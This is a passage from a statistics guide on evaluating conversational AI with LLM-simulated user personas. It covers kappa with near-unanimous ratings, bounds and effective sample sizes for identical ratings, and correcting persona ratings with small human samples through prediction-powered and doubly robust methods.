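The same difficulty affects measures of agreement between human judges. *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a platform on which medical students practise interviewing simulated patients. Three clinical experts read 2,350 messages from these patients and judged whether each one kept to the patient's script. At least 99.8% passed, yet the experts' agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa, was about 0.

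*Kappa* compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

An invented example with two raters and 1,000 messages shows what happens:

| | B passes it | B fails it |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes it** | 996 | 2 |
| **A fails it** | 2 | 0 |

The raters agree on 99.6% of the messages. But each passes 99.8% of them, and two people who each failed 0.2% at random would also agree 99.6% of the time (0.998² + 0.002²). Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is −0.002.

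Suppose each rater still fails two messages, but they have one in common. Agreement rises only to 99.8%, but kappa climbs to 0.50. If both raters fail the same two messages, kappa is 1. If neither fails any, kappa is undefined (0/0). A single shared failure among 1,000 messages can therefore change the result from no agreement beyond chance to moderate agreement.

Yang and colleagues found much higher kappas for labels that were more evenly split. Kappa was 0.84 for what the student was doing in a message, such as taking a history or making a diagnosis, and 0.56 for whether the student needed help, which was true of about a quarter of messages. It was 0.31 for whether the patient revealed information at a suitable pace, a check that 99.3% of messages passed.

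Yang and colleagues call the script result "degenerate" and attribute it to the lack of variation. They are right, but the low kappa should still be reported alongside the pass rate. The pass rate supports the claim that the experts found very few faults. The low kappa means there is no evidence that they agreed on which messages were faulty, so the study can't establish how well they would spot a bad patient. Publishing the counts would show both results, and adding some deliberately faulty messages would provide the variation needed to measure agreement.

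### How many different answers could have been missed

A standard deviation of 0 describes the ratings a team has collected. It doesn't prove that the next one would be the same. Suppose that each rating has a probability p of being something other than 5. The chance that 20 independent ratings are all 5s is (1 − p)²⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139.

So 13.9% is the 95% upper bound on the share of other answers. The bound depends heavily on the number of ratings:

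| Independent identical ratings | Upper bound on other answers |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |

If 13.9% of the experts' ratings would really have been 4s and the rest 5s, the true average would be 4.86. If that 13.9% would have been 1s instead, it would be 4.44. The usual confidence interval runs from 5.00 to 5.00, so it includes neither average.

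The bound is also useful when two systems both receive only 5s. Suppose versions A and B of the shop's refund agent each get twenty 5s. The difference between their averages is 0, and the usual t-test is undefined because it divides 0 by 0. Either true average could be as low as 4.44, so the versions could differ by about half a point in either direction.

The calculation assumes that the ratings are independent, but simulated ratings may not be. For example, at a temperature of 0 the model always chooses its most probable next word, so repeating a prompt normally gives the same answer, and 20 runs contain no more information than one. That probably didn't happen throughout the StarCraft study, because both possible sets of disclosed ratings contain three different values, and the two expert cards could have produced at most two if each always led to the same rating.

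The model may also have continued a pattern in its own ratings, which is harder to exclude. Chua and colleagues recommend generating several personas within one long prompt if the model can handle it. If they did this for the experts, the earlier ratings would have been in the model's context when it produced the later ones. They also discarded runs that contradicted the persona card, so the bound would apply only to runs that did not contradict it.

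### Why 20 runs are not 20 experts

Even with properly separate runs, the 13.9% describes a model's future answers to the same prompts. It isn't an estimate for expert players, because the published set contains only two StarCraft expert cards.

*Pseudoreplication* means treating repeated measurements of one thing as if they were measurements of separate things. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, gives the example of counting a million data packets from one run of a network experiment as a million experiments. By default, it recommends reducing each independent run to one number and doing the statistics on those numbers.

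Lin applies the same reasoning to language models. If a researcher gives a model the same prompt 20 times, the answers can be averaged into a single figure that counts as one observation. The answers may well be independent samples of the model's response to that prompt, but they are not independent in the way that answers from 20 people are. A study that treats them as answers from 20 people will report uncertainty intervals that are too narrow.

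The *effective sample size* is the number of independent ratings that would contain as much information as the ones collected. For n ratings with m runs per card, it is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the share of the variance that lies between cards rather than between runs of the same card. If ρ is 0, every run counts in full. If ρ is 1, only the number of cards matters.

The experts' ratings can't supply a value for ρ, since it would again be 0/0, but another study gives a rough idea. When Suchecki and Florès repeated questions to GPT-5-mini, the variation between runs was about 0.10 on a scale where the human variance is 1. The model's total variance was 0.62, so roughly 84% of it lay between personas. For two cards with ten runs each, this gives

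20 / (1 + 9 × 0.84) ≈ 2.3.

With 2.3 effective ratings instead of 20, the upper bound on the share of other answers rises from 13.9% to about 72%. More runs of the same two cards would barely help, since even a thousand would only raise the effective sample size to 2.4. Running 20 different cards once each would give an effective sample size of 20.

The 84% figure comes from very varied personas answering survey questions. Two cards describing similar experts might differ less, which would lower ρ. At ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size would be 3.6. Even that number would only indicate how well the study represents other cards of the same kind played by the same model.

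Lin advises treating results as descriptive when a study has fewer than about five independent models to generalise from. The same caution makes sense for a study with only two cards, which can report what happened with those cards but has no sound basis for a p-value about experts in general.

Adding more runs can make the result more misleading. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) considers a school that estimates how many students would answer a question correctly by having a language model answer as randomly chosen students. More simulated answers narrow the confidence interval around the model's average. If that average differs from the students' true average, a large enough sample will produce an interval that excludes the true one.

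### Whether unanimous personas predict agreement among people

Even so, a team might hope that when every expert persona gives a 5, real experts would at least agree more than usual.

When simulated users all give the same score, there are good reasons to doubt that real users would. *Are Large Language Models Chameleons?* (2024) compares GPT-3.5's answers with those of real people in the European Social Survey. On one question, the simulated women's average answer was nearly right, but the variance was "almost non-existent", while the real women's answers varied more. Suchecki and Florès cite another study in which GPT-3.5 gave identical or nearly identical answers every time to several nuanced social-science questions, as if there were one correct answer.

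*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) offers a more direct test, with preregistered hypotheses. The researchers used simulated respondents to predict the results of 22 survey questions. The predicted averages put the questions in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.71. The correlation for how much people would disagree on each question was only 0.31, which fell short of the threshold the researchers had set (p = 0.079).

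After training on answers from an earlier round of the survey, the model ranked the questions correctly by how much people disagreed, though it still underestimated the amount of disagreement. Unanimous answers from a model that has only been prompted are therefore weak evidence that people agree. The 22 questions may be too few to rule out a modest relationship between disagreement in the prompted model's answers and disagreement among people, but a team can't assume there is one.

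### Exact, ordinal and censored models

Statistical methods designed for short scales or for scores that reach a limit are better choices than ANOVA here. They rest on different assumptions about what a score of 5 means.

| Method | What a 5 means | Result with 20 identical 5s |
|---|---|---|
| Exact test | An answer higher than 4 | A valid p-value and an upper bound on other answers, if the ratings are independent |
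| Ordinal model | An attitude somewhere above the boundary between 4 and 5 | No finite estimate of the average attitude |
| Censored model | A score of 5 or more on a continuous scale | No estimate of the average or the spread |

An *exact test* calculates probabilities by counting the possible outcomes, without assuming a normal distribution. The Mann–Whitney test has an exact version, and the 13.9% bound is also an exact calculation. These methods make the fewest assumptions, but their conclusions are also the most limited. They can show that two sets of ratings differ, but not how much stronger the reaction behind one of them was.

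The ordered probit model from the previous section, an *ordinal model*, estimates the average attitude that makes the observed ratings most probable. When every rating is a 5, no such average exists, because a higher average always makes the ratings more probable. If the experts' average attitude were one standard deviation above the boundary for a 5, the chance of 20 consecutive 5s would be 3%. At two standard deviations it would be 63%, and at three it would be 97%. The software therefore either reports an error or stops at some arbitrary large number.

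The model can still give a lower limit on the average attitude. Assuming independent ratings and a normal distribution, at least 86.1% of the answers should be 5s, so the average attitude is at least 1.08 standard deviations above the boundary for a 5.

A Bayesian version always produces an estimate, because it combines the ratings with a *prior*, a statement of which values were plausible beforehand. When all the scores are the same, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. With a normal prior centred on the boundary, the most probable average is 1.8 if the prior's standard deviation is 1, 2.6 if it is 3, and 3.3 if it is 10. A study that uses this method should report the results for several priors.

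A *censored model*, such as the Tobit model, treats a score of 5, the maximum, as a measurement cut off at the top of the scale, like a thermometer's highest reading. It works when some scores fall below the maximum, because these show how widely the rest are likely to spread. When every score is at the maximum, a researcher has to use an estimate of the spread from another group, and even then can only find a lower bound for the average.

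The ordinal and censored models also assume that reactions scored 5 can differ in strength. This is reasonable for people. If two players both answer 5, one may be annoyed and the other furious, and a longer scale could separate them. A language model may have no reaction stronger than the 5 it gives. It may answer 5 because that is the most likely reply from a demanding expert whose opponent has just told them to expect defeat.

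None of these methods can show how the ratings would have differed on a longer scale, how much real experts would disagree, or why the model never chose a 4, because the ratings don't contain that information. Finding out requires collecting new ratings, for example after a milder message from the AI, with different expert cards, or from actual players.

### What a study may write

Chua and colleagues sensibly describe their results as preliminary and a source of hypotheses, and they acknowledge that the experts' maximum ratings may not represent a wider population. But they also claim that disclosure "powerfully shapes perceptions" and that it made experts regard the AI as less deceptive. Including the model, the cards and the number of runs in each claim would keep readers who see it out of context from mistaking it for a finding about people.

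| A study may write | It may not write |
|---|---|
| "The model gave the undisclosed AI a toxicity rating of 5 in all 20 expert runs." | "Experts unanimously found the undisclosed AI toxic." |
| "The averages differed by 2.30 points, and the two sets of ratings did not overlap." | "Disclosure has an enormous effect on expert players (d = 5.69)." |
| "If the runs were independent, up to 13.9% of further runs could give a different rating." | "The model will always give a 5." |
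| "The runs used two expert cards and one model, so we report no p-value for experts in general." | "We tested 20 experts in each condition." |
| "We could not calculate reliability, because the ratings did not vary." | "The ratings were perfectly reliable." |
| "Both versions received only 5s, so this scale could not compare them." | "Users were equally satisfied with both versions." |

For the StarCraft study, even the first permitted sentence should specify whether the undisclosed AI was the human-level or the superhuman one, and only the researchers can supply that detail.

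## Using a small human sample to check and correct the results

The shop can check whether real customers agree with its personas by asking some customers to rate conversations that simulated users have also rated. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two ways of using such human data. A team can try to show that simulated answers are close enough to human ones, then use only simulated answers in later studies. Or it can collect some human answers in every study and use them to correct the simulated ones.

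### Conditions for replacing people

Researchers who want to replace human participants with simulations usually show that a model reproduces some known human results and assume it will do as well elsewhere. In the largest attempt that Hullman and colleagues describe, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects in 156 psychology and management experiments. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people, so a team relying on these simulations would find many effects that don't exist.

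Drawing on work by Ludwig and colleagues, Hullman and colleagues give two conditions under which replacement would be safe. One is that the model has not seen the study's scenarios in training, since it might do well on published experiments from memory and badly on new ones. Companies rarely disclose what their leading models were trained on, so in practice this means using material newer than the model. A team can avoid this condition if it can list every scenario it cares about, such as every combination of product, fault and refund method, and have people answer a random sample from the list. The model's accuracy on that sample is a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole list, even if it has memorised parts of the list.

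The other condition is that the model's errors are unrelated to anything the study compares. Suppose simulated ratings are 0.2 too high for experts and 0.2 too low for novices. With equal numbers of each, the average is right, but the gap between the groups is wrong by 0.4. In a demonstration by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate biased a regression estimate by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

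This second condition is close to self-defeating, because checking it requires human answers to the same comparison the study is about, and a team that has those answers doesn't need to replace human participants with personas. Hullman and colleagues accept unadjusted simulations for exploring ideas but not for confirming a hypothesis.

### The basic correction

A team can use human ratings to correct simulated ratings even when the simulated ones are inaccurate. The cases people rated must come from the same population as the rest, or the team must know how to reweight them. The team also needs a simulator that nobody trained on those human ratings, and enough human ratings to estimate the simulator's error.

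Across any set of conversations, the average human rating equals the average simulated rating plus the average difference between the two. The first part is cheap to estimate from many conversations, and the second needs only the conversations that people also rated. If people rated n conversations and simulated users rated those and N others, the corrected average is

θ = F̄_N + (Ȳ_n − F̄_n),

where Ȳ_n is the average human rating, F̄_n is the average simulated rating of the same conversations, and F̄_N is the average simulated rating of the others.

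Suppose 100 customers rate their conversations 3.8 on average, while simulated users rate the same conversations 4.6 and 2,000 other conversations 4.5. The corrected average is 4.5 + (3.8 − 4.6) = 3.7. This is slightly below the customers' own average because the simulated users rated the customers' conversations slightly higher than the others, which suggests that these customers happened to get slightly better service than usual.

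If every simulated rating is the same number c, the formula becomes c + Ȳ_n − c = Ȳ_n. With 2,100 simulated 5s, the shop gets 5 + (3.8 − 5) = 3.8, which is just the customers' average. It would get the same answer if the personas had all said 2. Ratings with zero variance therefore don't make the estimate worse here, but the money spent generating them was wasted.

### How many people the simulated ratings are worth

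Simulated ratings that follow human ones only loosely add noise to the estimate. *Prediction-powered inference*, the best-known family of these corrections, deals with this through a weight λ:

θ = Ȳ_n − λ(F̄_n − F̄_N).

With λ = 0 this is the plain human average, and with λ = 1 it is the basic correction. If human and simulated ratings have standard deviations σ_Y and σ_F and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimate is

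σ_Y²/n − 2λρσ_Yσ_F/n + λ²σ_F²(1/n + 1/N).

This is smallest when λ = ρ(σ_Y/σ_F) × N/(N + n), which brings the variance down to

(σ_Y²/n) × (1 − ρ²N/(N + n)).

An average of m human ratings has a variance of σ_Y²/m, so the corrected estimate is worth

n / (1 − ρ²N/(N + n)) people.

The table applies this to the shop's 100 customers and 2,000 additional simulated ratings. The last column shows the basic correction, assuming human and simulated ratings are equally spread out.

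| Correlation with human ratings | Worth with the best weight | Worth with a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 188 people | 154 people |
| 0.3 | 109 people | 69 people |
| 0.2 | 104 people | 61 people |

When simulated ratings correlate only weakly with human ratings, the basic correction is worse than using the human ratings alone. The weighted version avoids this, but at a correlation of 0.3 it adds the equivalent of only nine people to the human sample. Even an unlimited number of simulated ratings would raise the effective sample size only to 110.

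The lower rows are the realistic ones. In SimulatorArena, ratings of single conversations correlated at 0.27 to 0.36. In one study Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones raised the effective sample to at most 11,275. In another, with 100 human responses, the effective sample grew by up to 14%. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports only a marginal improvement from the weighted correction when a model's preferences correlated weakly with people's. A method that first learned which comparisons the model tended to get right did considerably better.

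*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of people a study needs falls by a fraction of roughly ρ², where ρ is the correlation between simulated and human ratings. A correlation of 0.7 cuts that number by about half, and a correlation of 0.3 cuts it by 9%. The formulas become unreliable with fewer than about 20 human ratings. The best weight for the simulated ratings also has to be estimated from the data, which is difficult if nearly all of them are 5s and the apparent correlation depends on two or three exceptions.

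Hullman and colleagues ask whether a team with enough human data to estimate the error reliably might be just as happy using the human data alone. For the shop, I expect the answer is yes at a correlation of 0.3, since recruiting nine more customers is easier than building a simulation.

### Comparisons and groups

Correcting an overall average doesn't correct the groups within it. Suppose simulated ratings are a full point too high for novices and exactly right for experts. With equal numbers of each, the correction subtracts half a point from every rating, leaving novices' ratings half a point too high and experts' half a point too low. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) cites a study in which this kind of correction increased the bias for women by 58.5% while reducing it for non-Hispanic White people by 44.7%. To compare novices with experts, or version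 A with version B, a team needs human ratings for each and has to correct them separately.

A team might hope to learn the correction from past experiments and apply it to a new one without recruiting anybody. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* gives two requirements for this. First, once the simulated rating and the user's characteristics are known, knowing which version the person used must not help predict the human rating. Second, the relationship between simulated and human ratings must be the same in the new experiment as in the old ones.

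If customers enjoy version B's warmer tone but simulated users ignore it, the first requirement fails and the correction misses the improvement. In data from experiments by the media site Upworthy, raw model outputs recovered only 39% of the human effect, and a flexible calibration closed the gap. That calibration used human outcomes, which don't exist for an entirely new feature, and the paper describes tests of such features as "correct only by assumption".

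### Unrepresentative raters and missing ratings

The people who rate a system often differ from those who will use it, and some of them never finish. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, correct for both problems with two models. One predicts the human rating from the persona's rating, the rater's characteristics and the content of the conversation. The other gives each completed human rating a weight:

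weight = (share of target users / share of recruited raters) / probability of finishing.

If people over 65 make up 40% of the customers but 10% of the recruited raters, and half of them quit before rating anything, each rating that remains gets a weight of 4 / 0.5 = 8. The estimate is then

average predicted rating for the target users + weighted average of (human rating − predicted rating) among the raters.

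The method is called *doubly robust* because it can work if either model is good. If the predictions are right on average for every kind of case, the differences in the second term average out to zero whatever the weights are. If the weights are right, they make the raters representative, and the second term removes the error in the predictions. Two mediocre models may also be enough, because the requirement is that the product of their errors be small, but two bad models are not enough.

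Several assumptions remain. Customers and raters with the same recorded characteristics must, on average, give the same conversation the same rating. Every kind of case among the target users must also occur among the raters and have some chance of receiving a completed rating. Among raters with the same recorded characteristics, whether someone completes a rating must not depend on what that rating would have been.

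The last assumption fails if furious customers close the survey without giving a rating and nothing in the records identifies them. Tigre and Souto tried a closely related method on simulated data of this kind, and intervals that should have contained the true average 95% of the time did so at most 0.2% of the time. Evaluators can't detect the problem from the completed ratings, because they would need the missing ones to see it.

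Guerdan and colleagues tested their method on two datasets of conversations with AI systems. They used helpfulness ratings from 1 to 100 in PRISM and harmfulness ratings from 1 to 4 in DICES. In both, the rated conversations differed systematically from the target ones, and the researchers removed some ratings to imitate dropout. *Coverage* is how often a 95% interval contained the true average.

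| Estimate | PRISM: average error | PRISM: coverage | DICES: average error | DICES: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona ratings alone | 10.00 | 0% | 0.34 | 0% |
| Human ratings alone | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Weighted correction (PPI++) | 1.03 | 0% | 0.06 | 1% |
| Recalibrated correction (RePPI) | 0.63 | 66% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Doubly robust | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

The doubly robust method was clearly the best, although on DICES its intervals missed the true average about one time in seven instead of one in twenty. The weighted correction failed because it assumes the raters are representative.

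GPT-5 generated the "human" ratings behind the PRISM figures, so those figures are not evidence about people. The DICES figures used real human ratings. In the main comparison, the researchers made the persona ratings for both datasets by adding controlled errors to the ratings they were trying to predict, so the large error from using personas alone partly reflects the errors they chose to add. They also tested DICES with persona ratings generated by language models. GPT-5's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.43 and GPT-4o mini's at 0.23, and the doubly robust method again had better coverage than RePPI.

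### When personas can replace a field test

In a *field test*, or A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to real customers and compares the results. Kang (2026), in *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking*, proves that a persona panel can take its place as a benchmark for competing methods if and only if two conditions hold:

- The developers, or the program that is optimising the system, see only the overall score.
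- The score depends only on what they submitted, and not on who made it or how.

Under these conditions, replacing people with personas changes who does the judging but keeps the rules of the test the same, much like moving the test from New York to Jakarta.

This is a much weaker replacement than it sounds, because Kang doesn't require the personas' scores to match people's, or even to favour the same version. A shop whose customers live in New York would want to know whether people in Jakarta prefer the same refund agent, and the proof doesn't address that. The first condition also rules out reading individual conversations to find and fix faults, which teams often want to do with simulated users.

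Kang also works out how many ratings a panel needs. For two versions whose average scores differ by Δ, with a standard deviation of σ, the number of ratings per version that keeps the chance of ranking them wrongly below δ is at most

L = (2/κ) ln(1/δ), where κ = Δ²/(2σ²).

For a difference of 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a 5% chance of error, κ is 0.02 and L is 300. This is conservative, since an exact calculation for normally distributed scores gives about 135. In a trial with eight advertising campaigns, Kang reports requirements of 20 to 565. Those figures appear to use a base-10 logarithm where the proof uses a natural one, but they happen to be close to the exact requirement. Any number of ratings from the panel can establish only which version this model rates higher when it plays these personas.

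### Simulations for product decisions

In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026) used personas built on the MatrAIx system in twelve studies for industry partners. All the responses were simulated, and the paper presents the results as hypotheses to test on people.

Some of the hypotheses are specific enough to be useful. On a professional-networking website, 976 of 1,000 personas reached the signup page, but only 9 said they would register. Those who declined mostly had doubts about identity checks and what would happen to their documents. A designer could reasonably test a clearer privacy notice next, though the 0.9% is not a forecast of real signups.

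A study of a marketplace for remote inspections used two versions of GPT-5.6 to simulate the same customers. The two versions gave the same maximum price only 27.0% of the time, so that finding depends on the model. Both gave distrust of the person doing the inspection as the main obstacle for more than nine in ten customers. This agreement makes distrust a better candidate than price for a human study, though two models from one company could easily share a mistake.

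In another study, GPT-5.6 used personas to judge revisions to an accounting firm's contract. It accepted a version with new payment and liability terms 17.25 percentage points more often than one with only new liability terms. Without personas, it accepted the version with both changes 15.50 points less often than the other. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the personas may not explain the whole reversal. Showing both versions to a few dozen real clients could reveal which one clients accept more often, provided the difference is nearly as large as in the simulations.

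### A procedure

The human sample has to include the comparison the study makes. If the shop wants to claim that version B satisfies customers better than version A, it needs customers who have used each version. It should choose conversations from easy and difficult requests and from every customer group it intends to discuss.

Difficult requests should get extra places in the sample because simulated users are most likely to go wrong on them. As with persona quotas, the shop then has to weight the correction by how common each kind of request really is.

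Before anyone looks at the ratings, the shop should set some of them aside. With 300 rated conversations, it might use 200 to choose the user model and prompt and keep 100 for a final test. If a customer rated several conversations, all of them should go into the same set. If the team changes a prompt because of results on the 100 test conversations, those conversations can no longer serve as a final test.

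The simulated ratings then have to predict human ratings better than simple baselines do: the average human rating, the same model without a persona, and a small regression on facts such as whether the refund arrived and how many turns the conversation took. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) offers a useful measure for this comparison, the *equivalent sample size*, which is the smallest number of human cases from which a simple model learns to predict as well as the language model. If a regression needs data from about 30 customers to match the personas, the equivalent sample size is about 30.

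Testing whether a simulator ranks systems correctly requires several systems, because a simulator that guesses at random has a 1 in 2 chance of ordering two correctly but only a 1 in 24 chance with four. The human ranking may also be uncertain. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1, confirming a difference of 0.2 takes about 390 human ratings per system at the usual standards of significance and power, or about 360 when combined with simulated ratings that correlate with them at 0.3. With only 100 per system, the team may have to report a tie. The standard corrections also assume that earlier answers didn't affect which comparisons were chosen, so a team that chooses each new comparison based on earlier results needs a method designed for that, such as the one in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

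In Tigre and Souto's procedure, a team ends by trusting the simulated panel, correcting its estimate or discarding it. The team can trust the panel only if human ratings that weren't used for tuning support it on the question at hand. The correction requires a list of everyone invited, a record of who answered, and good reason to think that the missing ratings resemble those of similar people who did answer. If the panel fails and the team can't meet these requirements, it should discard the estimate. The decision applies only to one kind of question, one population and one version of the model and prompt, so the team would need to check again after an update.

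### What to report

A reader can judge a corrected result only if the study reports the human data behind it:

- how many people the team invited, how many finished, and how they differ from the intended users;
- how the team chose the cases, including any groups it oversampled and the weights it used;
- the human average, the raw simulated average and the corrected average, each with an interval;
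- the correlation between human and simulated ratings of the same cases, overall and for each group, with the number of cases behind it;
- the weight λ and the number of people that the corrected estimate is worth;
- which human ratings the team used for tuning, which it kept for the final test, and whether the model could have seen the cases in training;
- the results of the simple baselines;
- the ranking of the systems according to people and according to simulated users, including ties;
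- the number of simulated runs that failed or gave no valid answer, for each system;
- whether the main result survived a change of user model and the removal of the personas.
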